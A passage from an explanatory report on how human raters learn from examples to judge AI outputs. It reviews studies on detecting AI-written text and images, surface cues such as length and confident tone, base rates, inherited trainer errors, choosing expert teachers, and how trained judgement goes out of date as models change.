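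The 65.1% is an average over the whole session, including the first few pairs, so it probably understates how well people were doing by the end. But the researchers never tested anyone after the feedback stopped. The feedback screen also showed each person's success rate so far, which may have made them try harder. Most raters and graders see one passage at a time, which is harder to judge than two side by side.

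Any of three differences could explain why right-or-wrong feedback helped these readers but not Group A at Penn. Group A had a harder task, because they had to find the sentence where a text switches from human to machine writing, while the Czech readers chose between two passages. The Czech readers could also learn more from each correction because they could compare a human and a machine continuation directly. Finally, Group A had no incentive to learn.

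### People who had already learned

The best human detectors of AI-written text on record had no training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five freelancers to judge 60 non-fiction articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers rarely used AI or never used it for writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and was almost perfect. So the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who were nearly as good.

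| | Four people who seldom wrote with AI | Five frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles they caught | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles they wrongly called AI | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The frequent users then judged 240 more articles, including some by other models and some that the researchers had altered to escape detection. Nobody told them which verdicts had been wrong. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong about one of them.

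Much of that near-perfect record comes from taking a majority vote. If five people each catch 92.7% of AI articles and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will miss only about one article in 290. Individually, they caught between 59% and 97% of the AI articles, and the lowest rate came from someone whose method failed on a newer model. Hiring one frequent user instead of five would therefore be riskier than the headline result suggests.

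Russell and colleagues also compared how people explained their judgements. People who seldom used AI took any unusual word as a sign of AI writing, whereas frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". AI models write more grammatically than humans, but the infrequent users expected the opposite. They also took any neutral tone as a sign of AI, so they misjudged a lot of ordinary journalism as AI-written.

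Frequent users might have learned this from editing chatbot drafts. They knew where each draft came from, so each one was a correctly labelled example. By that count, they had seen far more examples than the workers who practised on three texts. But nobody assigned them to use ChatGPT, and people who edit for a living may be unusually attentive readers who might have done well after much less exposure.

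The researchers also turned the experts' explanations into a written guide and gave it to AI models to test whether they could do the same job. With the guide, GPT-4o detected 80% of articles by o1-Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, up from 57% without it. When o1-Pro's articles were written in a disguised style, GPT-4o detected only 3%, while the experts' majority vote detected all of them. The guide may have left out something the experts knew, or GPT-4o may have applied it badly. To test fairly whether this skill can be written down, researchers would need to give the guide to inexperienced people, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with their page on chick sexing.

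The earlier *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues, 2019) also found a gap between groups of raters. Crowd workers judged short passages poorly, and over 70% of their "definitely" votes were for a human author, although a machine had written half of the passages. A separate group of trained "expert raters" exceeded 70% accuracy on the longest passages. As with the freelancers, the groups contained different people, so we can't attribute the whole gap to training.

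Most readers don't seem to have learned to recognise AI-written text through everyday exposure to it. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news items from 1,054 people who had taken no training course in the task. They rated items by six language models as no more machine-like than items by people, and their performance declined after about 30 items. Small open models fooled them as easily as GPT-4o did. These findings are much like the result for GPT-3 five years earlier, and simply judging more items does not appear to help.

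### Half an hour with images

The most recent training experiment, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 US government analysts. Each judged 40 images of people, attended a half-hour talk, and then judged another 40. They received no feedback on their verdicts. The AI images came from 2024 systems, including Midjourney and Adobe Firefly, so this is also evidence about older models.

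Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, gave the talk, which described five kinds of giveaway: impossible anatomy, an over-polished style, objects that could not work, violations of physics such as inconsistent shadows, and scenes that make no cultural or historical sense. The slides showed 50 AI images, with the suspicious areas marked, and 7 real photographs. The photographs had flaws with ordinary causes, such as file compression, so that analysts would not treat every flaw as proof of a fake.

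The researchers report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, from 72% to 82%. The real gain was probably smaller. Half of the analysts judged one set of images (set A) before the talk and another (set B) after it, and the other half did the reverse. The published regression gives these averages:

| Order | Before the talk | After the talk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, then set B | 72% | 73% | +1 |
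| Set B, then set A | 68% | 78% | +10 |

The 9 points are the difference between the two groups' changes. Both groups heard the talk, so subtracting one change from the other removes the talk's effect and leaves mostly the difference in difficulty between the two sets. Set A was easier, which lowered the measured gain for analysts who began with it and raised it for those who finished with it. Averaging the two changes instead cancels out the difference in difficulty and gives a gain of about 5.5 points.

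The same correction reverses the study's most striking claim, that training helped people more with real photographs than with AI images. Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 14 points on real photographs and only 4 on AI images. In Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026), Groh says that helping people recognise real images is "actually the hardest thing to do". Averaging the changes over both orders gives a rise of about 3 points on real photographs and 8 on AI images. A second analysis in the paper, which does average over both orders, fits these figures. It shows that people clearly improved at telling the two kinds of image apart, with a slight and statistically insignificant shift towards calling images fake.

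That is still a decent result for half an hour. Kamali and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chen and others in which training raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real ones by 5. The analysts do not seem to have become less accurate on real images. However, they all heard the talk, so nobody knows how much they would have improved just from judging 40 images first.

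The talk helped beginners most. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics gained about 9 points, those with less than a year's experience 5, and those with more than a year's experience 2. These figures are rough because each group had around ten people, but they match the pattern among English examiners, where newcomers also had the most to gain. Being an intelligence analyst was no advantage in itself, since before the talk the analysts did about as well as members of the public had done on a larger collection of the same images.

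Kamali and colleagues summarise two other image studies that compare teaching methods directly. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg found that a written checklist of visual clues, with no pictures or feedback, made no significant difference. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel tested five short courses and got the best results from pictures with the telltale flaws pointed out and explained, which beat both written tips and practice with feedback. Annotated examples look like the best single method here, though they depend on flaws a teacher can point to, unlike the missing deadline in the condo seller's tax memo.

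### Teaching people where an AI goes wrong

A few experiments come closer to a grader's work by teaching people when an AI is likely to be mistaken. The best developed of these began with a theory of how people generalise from examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) assume that a learner starts with a habit, such as asking the AI whenever a question looks hard. They also assume that each example teaches the learner whether to rely on the AI for that question, and that the learner applies the lesson to other questions within a certain radius of the example.

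For a new question, the learner relies on the AI if

Σ similarity to examples where the AI was the better choice > Σ similarity to examples where the learner was

Both sums include only the examples whose radius covers the new question. If none does, the learner falls back on the prior habit. This resembles the exemplar model, except that distant examples have no influence.

The theory yields a method for choosing examples. A program tries every available example with every possible radius and picks the combination that would most reduce the errors the person and the AI make as a team. It adds that example to the lesson and repeats the search, accounting for what the learner should now know. Computer scientists call this kind of method greedy because it makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead.

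Suppose a learner hands 100 questions to an AI that gets all 20 soccer questions and all 10 politics questions wrong, and the other 70 right. The team makes 30 errors. Unaided, the learner would get 70% of any set of questions right. An example that teaches them to answer the soccer questions themselves would fix 14 errors, and one about politics would fix 7, so the program picks soccer first. The radius, meaning how widely the learner applies the example, matters as much as the topic. If the learner concludes from the soccer example that the AI is bad at sport in general, and there are 20 questions on other sports, they will also answer those themselves and get 6 wrong, so the example will fix only 8 errors on balance.

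The best examples therefore depend on what the learner can already do. In a simulation, learners finished 16.7 points short of the best achievable accuracy without any teaching. After 30 examples, they were 13.5 points short if the program had no information about which questions they could answer alone, and 6.4 points short if it did. Most of the benefit was lost without that information, and anyone who gives every new rater the same examples is also working without it.

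Mozannar and colleagues then tried the method on crowd workers, without information about each worker's abilities. The workers could answer questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or press a button to let an AI answer. The researchers simulated the AI, making it always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty workers went through nine teaching examples. For each, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at two further examples that showed the boundaries of the topic, and wrote a lesson in their own words. They then answered 15 test questions without feedback.

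The researchers read the lessons the 50 workers had written, without seeing their test results, and judged that 25 of them had worked out where the AI went wrong, such as on a particular topic. These workers scored 62.8 on the test and the other 25 scored 53.5, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. Some of the others had misjudged how widely their lessons applied. One wrote that the AI is "good at people", when the topic was narrower, such as musicians.

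The 9-point gap may not come from learning the right lesson, because workers were not randomly assigned to those two groups. Careful readers would probably write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly. Whether workers were taught at all was random, and the difference there was much smaller, with taught workers averaging 58.2 and untaught workers 57.6. However, the untaught workers had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Teaching improved people's results on the questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worsened them on the questions they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

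The evidence is firmer that the choice and presentation of examples affected how many people learned the lesson. A third group of 50, also randomly assigned, saw twice as many examples, but a different program had chosen them, and they did not include the ones marking the edges of each topic. Only 14 of the 50 wrote accurate lessons, so the extra examples did not make up for their lower quality.

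If half of the learners can't put the pattern into words, one option is to describe it for them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a program to find groups of cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model to describe each group in a sentence. The language model first described one group of road images as highways at night in different weather. After comparing them with similar images outside the group, it added that the road was clear of traffic.

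Learners saw a card with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on various kinds of image. They then judged an example from each group, found out whether they and the AI were right, and read a description of the group with advice on whether to rely on the AI. At the end they repeated any examples they got wrong.

Trained people were about 5 points more accurate than untrained people at judging whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The training had no effect on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge across dozens of subjects. Displaying the advice beside each MMLU question, without the training, made people less accurate. The traffic-light training combined rules, examples, correction and a table of statistics, so the 5-point gain can't be attributed to the rules alone.

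Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the MMLU training failed. They found that GPT-3.5, the model used in the training, made errors in patterns that people could learn. It was wrong at least a third of the time in every mathematics subject they examined. But when they tested the 2023 program on patterns they already knew about, its descriptions matched those patterns only moderately well, so the learners may have studied the wrong rules.

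The earlier study also measured success by how many questions people and AI answered correctly together. A learner can know that the AI is unreliable on a question but have no better answer. If the AI is right on 60% of statistics questions and the learner can only guess among four options, ignoring the AI lowers the learner's accuracy from 60% to 25%. But for the blurred roads, people averaged 72% on their own and the AI 78%, so a person who knew when to overrule the AI could often do better.

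Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people to say only whether they would use the AI for each question, before and after reading descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen became better at predicting its failures, but the improvement was very uneven.

| Subject of the question | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
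| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Nearly all the subjects in which people improved were named in the descriptions. In the subjects where they got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that did not really fit, which is the difficulty Polanyi raised about recognising when a rule applies. The study had no untaught group, and people answered the same questions twice, so some of the change may have come from thinking about them again. The participants were doctoral students and their friends. The researchers had tried crowd workers first, but even after rewriting the instructions they trusted only two of six to have understood the task.

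In the 2021 experiment, the workers who were taught decided whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it, so they weren't judging the answer itself. They were learning how reliable the AI was on each topic, which would help a grader decide which tax memos to read twice but not what to look for in them.

### Why some training worked

The size of a gain depends a good deal on what researchers compared the learners with.

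| Study | Training | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 3 texts with answers and reasons | Untrained workers from an earlier round | +5 points |
| Dugan and colleagues | Many rounds with answers, a guide and a reward | Students with neither guide nor reward | Improved with practice; the others did not |
| Milička and colleagues | 17 pairs with answers | Random group with the same practice and no answers | +10 points |
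| Russell and colleagues | None (regular use of AI for writing) | People who seldom wrote with AI | About +42 points |
| Kamali and colleagues | 57 annotated images | The same people beforehand | About +5.5 points |
| Mozannar and colleagues (2021) | 9 examples with answers | Random group without teaching | About zero |
| Mozannar and colleagues (2023) | Rules, examples and answers | People without the training | +5 points on roads, none on MMLU |

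The number of examples people had seen might explain why some judged AI outputs better than others, but none of these experiments randomly assigned people to different amounts of the same training, so its effect is still unknown. Training on three texts helped little, and the frequent ChatGPT users, who had probably seen thousands, did best by far. But Penn's Group A practised for half an hour without measurable improvement, and the crowd workers who saw 18 examples learned less than those who saw nine. Kamali and colleagues suggest that their 50 AI images taught more than the five in Geissler's course because they were more numerous and varied, but they admit this is speculation.

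Feedback has the strongest support, because the Czech experiment varied it at random and kept everything else much the same. But Group A's results show that feedback isn't sufficient, and Geissler's comparison shows that it isn't always the best method. A reasonable reading is that right-or-wrong feedback helps people who hold a false belief that the feedback can expose, as the Czech readers did about readability.

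Choosing the right people could matter more than training them. The gap between frequent users and everyone else is several times larger than any gain from a course. An organisation can find good judges, without knowing what made them good, by testing applicants on items whose source it knows. Selection also affects the experiments. Clark and colleagues discarded the work of 445 people, nearly a fifth of participants, mostly because their explanations were copied, vague or off the point. The trained workers who remained were more conscientious than the average crowd worker, so the same course might help less in an ordinary project.

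Finally, Kahneman and Klein's first condition is that people can develop skill only where visible features correlate with the outcome. GPT-4o had verbal habits that an attentive reader could pick up. GPT-3's faults were harder to identify, and workers gave contradictory reasons for their judgements of it. This could plausibly explain why the studies' results differ, but the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and methods, and nobody has tested the same training on both a model with obvious habits and one without.

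People can also miss a dependable clue. Half of those who were taught about the simulated AI of 2021 missed the pattern in its errors, even though that pattern was cleaner than any real system's.

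## What learners wrongly take from examples

Learners can miss a reliable clue, but they can also come to rely on one that later misleads them. A judged example includes features that had nothing to do with the verdict. From one set of chatbot answers, a new rater might learn that good answers are long, that nearly all answers are acceptable, or that a kind of mistake the trainer overlooks isn't a mistake.

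### Surface cues

Suppose a trainer gives a new rater 20 medical answers to study, 10 sound and 10 unsound. Nine of the sound answers and two of the unsound ones are long. The rater, who knows little medicine, concludes that long answers are sound. The rater then starts work on a chatbot whose answers are long 90% of the time, whether sound or unsound.

| | Long | Short | Correct verdicts if "long" means "sound" |
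|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 10 sound | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Training: 10 unsound | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| In use: 100 sound | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| In use: 100 unsound | 90 | 10 | 10 |

A rater who judges by length gets 17 of 20 verdicts right in training, or 85%. In use, the same rater gets 100 of 200 right, or 50%, which is no better than chance, and passes 90 of the 100 unsound answers. A qualifying test drawn from the same pool as the training examples wouldn't reveal this, because 85% is above a pass mark of 80% like the one in *SafeTutors*. An applicant who ignored length and judged 75% of answers correctly on their medical merits would fail that test, despite being far more accurate in use.

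Correcting a rater who judges by length may not help much during training, since length gives the wrong verdict on only 3 of the 20 examples and the rater can dismiss those as exceptions. The trainer can instead choose examples in which length doesn't predict soundness. If 5 of the 10 sound answers and 5 of the 10 unsound ones are long, judging by length works only half the time, and the rater has a reason to look for something better. But the trainer can only do this for a cue they already suspect. Research on how people rate AI text helps by showing which cues raters favour before training.

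Learners can mistake a confident tone for accuracy. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write some answers in an assertive tone and others in a cautious one. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The workers missed errors in general, but missed more in the assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality, given by separate groups of people, had a correlation of .68. The models are long out of date, and the researchers concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

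*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 AI responses that 1,396 people had rated on a 100-point scale in late 2023. Participants had first given their highest importance ratings to helpfulness and factual accuracy, but among answers to the same question, length correlated with their ratings more strongly than any other feature measured. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. People also thought longer answers were more factual, while the density of names and numbers in an answer was almost unrelated to how factual it seemed. Some of this preference for length may be sensible, since a longer answer can contain more of what someone wanted to know.

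Citations are a third cue. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on AI answers that cite web pages, and used an AI model to check whether the citations supported the claims beside them. Voters favoured answers with more supporting citations (a coefficient of .29) and, almost as much, answers with more irrelevant ones (.27). The coefficient for length was .33, so an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 58% of the votes.

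Voters on a similar platform for scientific questions were more discerning. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 102 researchers an hour of training before they voted. The coefficient for length was .14, which means the longer answer got about 54% of the votes, and irrelevant or contradictory citations counted against an answer (−.15). The training could explain the difference, but so could the fact that the researchers had all published at least two papers, or that the platform put every answer into the same plain format.

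Expertise alone does not reliably stop raters from favouring longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and found no significant effect of length after accounting for which models wrote the answers and how much of the content was unique. In a second dataset, where 31 PhD-level annotators judged research answers, one standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points. That dataset has only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models, so a preference for the wordier model could look like a preference for length.

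The evidence on examiners is slightly more encouraging. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, report that neat handwriting often raises the marks teachers give but does not seem to sway experienced examiners. They suggest that clear mark schemes and well-run standardisation meetings may be the reason. However, one study found that examiners of A-level English literature gave higher marks to longer answers and to answers with more quotations, which are similar to citations, though those answers may have been better.

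Feedback can also make learners rely less on a surface cue, as it did for the Czech readers who judged by readability, but only if the cue is often wrong. If readability had pointed to the right answer in 85% of the pairs, as length does in the medical example, feedback would probably have made the readers rely on it more.

### One misleading resemblance

Under the exemplar model, a single close match can outweigh several distant ones, even if the resemblance is irrelevant. *Influence of a single example on subsequent electrocardiogram interpretation* (Hatala, 1999) tested this with electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Medical students and family medicine residents (qualified doctors in further training) studied example ECGs, each with a short story about the patient, and then diagnosed new ones. Some of the new patients' stories resembled an earlier one,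 but the correct diagnosis was different.

The residents got 46% right when the patient's history was unfamiliar and 23% when it resembled one they had seen. The students did equally well either way. Only the residents, who had more training, were misled, perhaps because they had learned to use a patient's history and the students had not.

A later experiment suggests that mixing the practice examples is a remedy. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Hatala, Brooks and Norman (2003) taught 66 first-year medical students the same heart conditions and gave them the same practice ECGs in different orders. One group practised on each condition straight after learning about it. The other finished the lesson first and then practised on a mixture, comparing each ECG with the next. On six new ECGs, the mixed-practice group scored 47% and the other group scored 30%.

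The likely reason is that students who have just heard about one condition know the diagnosis before they look at the tracing, so they never have to work out what separates it from other conditions. Students were assigned by session rather than strictly at random, but the group with mixed practice took the lesson earlier in the course, which should have put it at a disadvantage. Trainers of AI raters could apply the result at no cost by shuffling sound answers, factual errors and unsafe advice together instead of presenting them one category at a time.

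### The proportion of good and bad examples

Learners also pick up from a training set how common each verdict is. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) studied crowd workers who judged whether products matched a shopper's search. A phone case, for example, does not match a search for the phone. Workers had to get through a 20-item training module and saw more training items as they worked, with an explanation whenever they made a mistake. The researchers randomly assigned them to five training sets that differed in the share of items whose correct label was "not matching". In the real test, that share was 83%.

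| "Not matching" in the training set | Average worker's accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% |
| 23% | 70.8% |
| 47% | 74.9% |
| 56% | 76.3% |
| 84% | 79.0% |

Individual workers did best when the training set had the same proportions as the test. That doesn't mean they had become good at the task, because every group's average was below the 83% that someone would have scored by answering "not matching" every time. Majority votes, however, were most accurate when workers had trained on the most even set, at 87.7%, compared with 85% when the training set matched the test.

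Expectations can explain both results. A worker who combines the evidence about an item with what past examples have suggested would reason like this:

odds of a match = odds of a match in the examples × strength of the evidence

Suppose a product has features that are three times as common among matches as among non-matches. A worker whose examples were half matches puts the odds of a match at 1 × 3, or 3 to 1, and calls it a match. A worker whose examples were 16% matches gets (16/84) × 3, or about 0.6 to 1, and says it doesn't match. If only 16% of products are matches, the second worker will be right more often. But a group with the same expectation will miss the same unusual items, and a vote can cancel out errors only when people make them on different items.

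The right mix of examples depends on how the project will use the verdicts. When one rater decides alone and all mistakes are equally serious, realistic proportions are better. When several raters vote, an even mix may be better, though its advantage was under three percentage points and was measured with only one training set of each kind. An even mix also seems better when the rare verdict is the important one. If only one answer in 50 is unsafe, a rater who trains on realistic proportions will see almost no unsafe answers and learn that passing every answer is nearly always right. The English examiners became stricter after seeing mid-band scripts, which suggests that the level of the examples matters as well as their proportions.

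### The work that came just before

After training, raters still treat each piece of work they judge as an example when judging the next. Meadows and Billington describe an experiment in which student teachers gave average essays lower marks after five good essays than after five poor ones. In another, with practising teachers and science reports, two pieces of contrasting quality were enough to change the mark given to the next report. A rater who has just judged a strong model's answers will therefore probably be too harsh on a mediocre model's.

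Several remedies failed. Researchers warned markers about the effect and asked them to sort the essays into rough categories before giving final marks, but these markers were influenced as much as those who knew nothing about it. Scoring separate features did no better than giving one overall mark. Giving markers model essays to consult didn't remove the effect either. One study found that the effect faded after people had marked several essays, but another found it just as strong late in the series.

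Randomising the order is the sensible response, because no AI system will then consistently follow a stronger one. This makes comparisons between systems fairer but does not make any single verdict more accurate. English exam boards did not randomise scripts marked on paper, and examiners marked one school at a time. *Research into marking quality* (2009), from QCA, the authority then responsible for England's national tests, notes that on-screen marking could allow a school's scripts to be split between markers, which would show how much this helps. QCA had not yet been able to try it.

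### Inherited error

People who learn from examples pick up the trainer's mistakes along with the trainer's skill. *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition* (Jacobs and Campbell, 1961) showed that a mistake can persist long after the people who introduced it have left. Volunteers in a dark room estimated how far a point of light moved. The light was still but appeared to drift, and people who judged alone typically said it moved about four inches. The researchers planted assistants in some groups to say about 15 inches, then replaced the members of each group one at a time. Newcomers who had never met an assistant still gave inflated estimates, and the estimates took several generations of replacements to fall back.

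They fell back because each newcomer could also see the light. Evaluators often have no such check. If their trainer doesn't know about a drug interaction, they will all pass answers that ignore it, and their high agreement will hide the mistake. Le and colleagues list shared cultural bias, as well as correctness, among the reasons workers may agree.

The way an organisation defines accuracy can make the trainer's mistakes impossible to find. QCA explains that in England's national tests, the correct mark was defined as the one the most senior marker would have given. Senior markers also checked samples of other people's marking with the original marks in view, and they tended to adjust those marks slightly instead of marking afresh. They disagreed with the original marks more when those marks were hidden, so seeing them had made the marking look more reliable than it was.

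In 2008 the agency running the tests replaced these samples with benchmark scripts, whose marks senior staff had agreed in advance and hidden from the markers. This stops markers from copying a mark during the check, but it can't correct errors that they and the senior staff learned from the same source. Such shared errors may also be why double marking has disappointed. A study for the agency found that it worked better when the second marker couldn't see the first mark, but even then reliability improved very little. Finding a shared error requires someone who learned elsewhere, or a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's training, such as a planted error or what happened to the patient.

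Even an evaluator who notices a mistake may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos, including some verdicts with planted errors. They agreed less with the faulty verdicts than with the correct ones, so they often noticed that something was wrong. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%).

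Training can also teach unintended habits. QCA describes a study of 359 people marking GCSE English, in which training made them use a narrower range of marks, although it was meant to widen the range. The report gives no reason, but the markers may have been playing safe. A marker who thinks the reference mark is equally likely to be 2 or 8 can give a 5 and be at most three marks out. A project that scores raters by their distance from the reference rewards the same caution, and will then find it hard to tell a good AI system from an average one. Checking the spread of raters' scores, as well as their distance from the reference, would reveal the problem.

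### False confidence

People who have studied examples tend to think they have learned more than they have. In Kardas and O'Brien's *Easier Seen Than Done* (2018), people who watched a video of a dart thrower 20 times predicted higher scores for themselves than people who watched it once, but they scored no higher. The same happened with the moonwalk and an online game. Repeated watching made the skill seem familiar because it taught people which steps to take, but it did not teach them what carrying out those steps is like. People who had watched a juggler became less sure that they had improved when they held the pins themselves.

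A learner who only reads an expert's verdicts is like someone who only watches darts being thrown. Each verdict seems obvious once the expert has explained it, and the learner never finds out whether they would have noticed the fault. Learners can test this by judging each example before seeing the answer, but even that may not be enough. Crowd workers in Clark and colleagues' experiment did this with three texts and gained more in confidence than in accuracy. The Czech readers, who had 17 pairs with answers, ended up most accurate when they were most certain.

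Seeing better work may not show weak performers where they stand. In the third study of *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) had students take a grammar test and estimate how they compared with others. The bottom quarter scored around the 10th percentile on average but put their grammar ability at the 67th. Weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top graded five other students' tests, which covered the full range of quality, and then assessed themselves again. The top students raised their estimates after seeing that others did worse than they had assumed, but the bottom students did not lower theirs. The bottom students' grades also matched the true scores less closely, with an average correlation of .37, against .66 for the top students. If they couldn't tell that another student's answers were better, they had no reason to lower their opinion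 of their own.

Critics say the gap between performance and self-assessment is largely a statistical artifact. Suppose every student guessed the 65th percentile, regardless of how they had done. The bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, would overestimate their rank by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, at 87.5, would underestimate it by 22.5. The usual graph would appear even though the weak students had no less insight than anyone else. Krueger and Mueller (2002) made an argument of this kind, combining people's tendency to rate themselves above average with regression to the mean, which is the tendency of extreme scores on one measure to go with less extreme scores on another that is imperfectly correlated with it. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) found little sign of the effect in people's estimates of their own intelligence when they used methods that avoid the problem.

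Kruger and Dunning replied that regression doesn't explain why weak performers were worse at grading others' work, or why a short logic lesson in their fourth study made weak performers both more skilled and more modest. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) compared statistical models of large new samples. The models fitted the data better when they assumed that weak performers were less able to tell which of their answers were right. Probably, statistical effects explain much of the gap in the graph, but a real difference in insight remains. The grading result, which comes from only 36 students, matters more than the graph for training evaluators, and the regression criticism barely affects it. It suggests that showing weak raters good work will not correct their judgement unless someone also teaches them what makes the work good.

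### Choosing a teacher

Learners could avoid many of these problems by choosing a good teacher, but choosing one takes some of the judgement they lack. In *What Money Cannot Buy*, a 2020 essay on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that money buys expertise only for people who can recognise it. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, a couple of decades before Edward Jenner's vaccine. A king can offer a fortune for a remedy, but the offer will attract quacks as well as anyone with a method that works, and he can't tell them apart. An AI company that hires specialists to write its reference scores has the same difficulty if nobody on its staff knows the subject.

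In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

Arguments are the riskiest evidence for a beginner to rely on, because an expert can be quick and fluent in debate without being right. Goldman accepts that a novice who can't follow the substance might still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them. But people easily mistake confidence for knowledge. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers missed more errors in assertive answers.

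Agreement among experts helps only if they reached their views separately. Goldman's test compares how likely a second expert is to agree if the first is right with how likely they are to agree if the first is wrong. For example, a novice might give the first expert a 50% chance of being right. If an independent colleague would agree 80% of the time when that expert is right and 30% of the time when the expert is wrong, the colleague's agreement raises the chance to 73%. Disciples who always agree leave it at 50%, however many of them there are. Raters who all learned from one trainer are close to being disciples, so their support is little help in deciding whether to learn from that trainer.

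The value of a credential depends on how the awarding body assessed people. It is the strongest evidence of competence when the body tested them on cases with known outcomes, and the weakest when it asked established experts whether they approved of the newcomer. Signs of bias, such as a consultant's stake in the product under review, can be a reason to distrust someone, but they don't show that anyone else is competent.

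Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculations but can see whether the predicted eclipse occurs. Similarly, a manager who can't program can see whether the code a reviewer approved keeps crashing. The manager also needs to count how often rejected code fails, because a reviewer may look good merely by rejecting nearly everything.

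When outcomes take years to appear, an organisation can build a track record for candidate teachers by testing them on items with planted errors or settled answers. The test needs more than a handful of items. If one candidate judges 90% of such items correctly and another judges 70% correctly, the better candidate will score higher only about 81% of the time on a ten-item test, but over 99% of the time on a 50-item test.

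Someone has to supply the answers to the training examples, and a novice can do so only when the answers can be checked against facts or by a machine. For other examples, an organisation can ask two teachers from different backgrounds to judge the same cases independently. If they disagree, the organisation will know, before it trains raters, that one of them would teach something doubtful.

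## Whether trained judgement lasts when AI systems change

People can only learn from examples of work by AI systems that already exist. Developers keep replacing those systems, and newer ones may not make the errors that the examples show. Developers may also train systems on human approval, which rewards errors that raters don't notice.

### Errors that newer systems stop making

Suppose a grader has learned from examples to check AI-written tax memos, and catches 80% of wrong figures but only 20% of missing deadlines. An older system makes both kinds of error, while a newer one gets every figure right but still leaves out deadlines.

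| In 100 memos | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 15, of which the grader catches 12 | 0 |
| Missing deadlines | 5, of which the grader catches 1 | 5, of which the grader catches 1 |
| Share of faulty memos caught | 65% | 20% |
| Faulty memos passed | 7 | 4 |

The grader is as skilled as before and clients receive fewer faulty memos, but the grader's checks now achieve very little. An organisation that still relies on the 65% it measured last year will think it is much better protected than it is.

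The flaws in fake photographs of faces have also changed. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 images from five generators released between 2020 and 2025. In images from the three oldest generators, more than half of the faces with earrings had a mismatched pair, and more than half of those with glasses had lopsided glasses. Images made with GPT-5, the newest, had neither fault. Their most common flaw was that they looked too perfect, which was not found in any of the images from the three oldest generators.

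The researchers then randomly assigned 524 people to one of the generators and one of two short courses. The specific course had a video of one to three minutes and five practice questions, all about the assigned generator. The general course had a five-minute video and ten practice questions covering all five generators. Both courses explained the answer to each question. The table shows the share of single images that people correctly called real or fake.

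| Generator | General course, before | After | Specific course, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% | 68% | 58% | 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% | 72% | 65% | 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73% | 77% | 70% | 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88% | 81% | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75% | 76% | 82% | 94% |

For the two newest generators, the general course didn't help or made people's judgement worse, partly because it led them to call more real photographs fake. The course included examples from those generators, so adding new examples to an old set may not be enough if the old ones stay in. However, people on the specific course studied the generator they were about to be tested on, whereas evaluators often don't know which system produced the work they are judging. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gains may come from practice, but the comparison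 between the courses is still fair.

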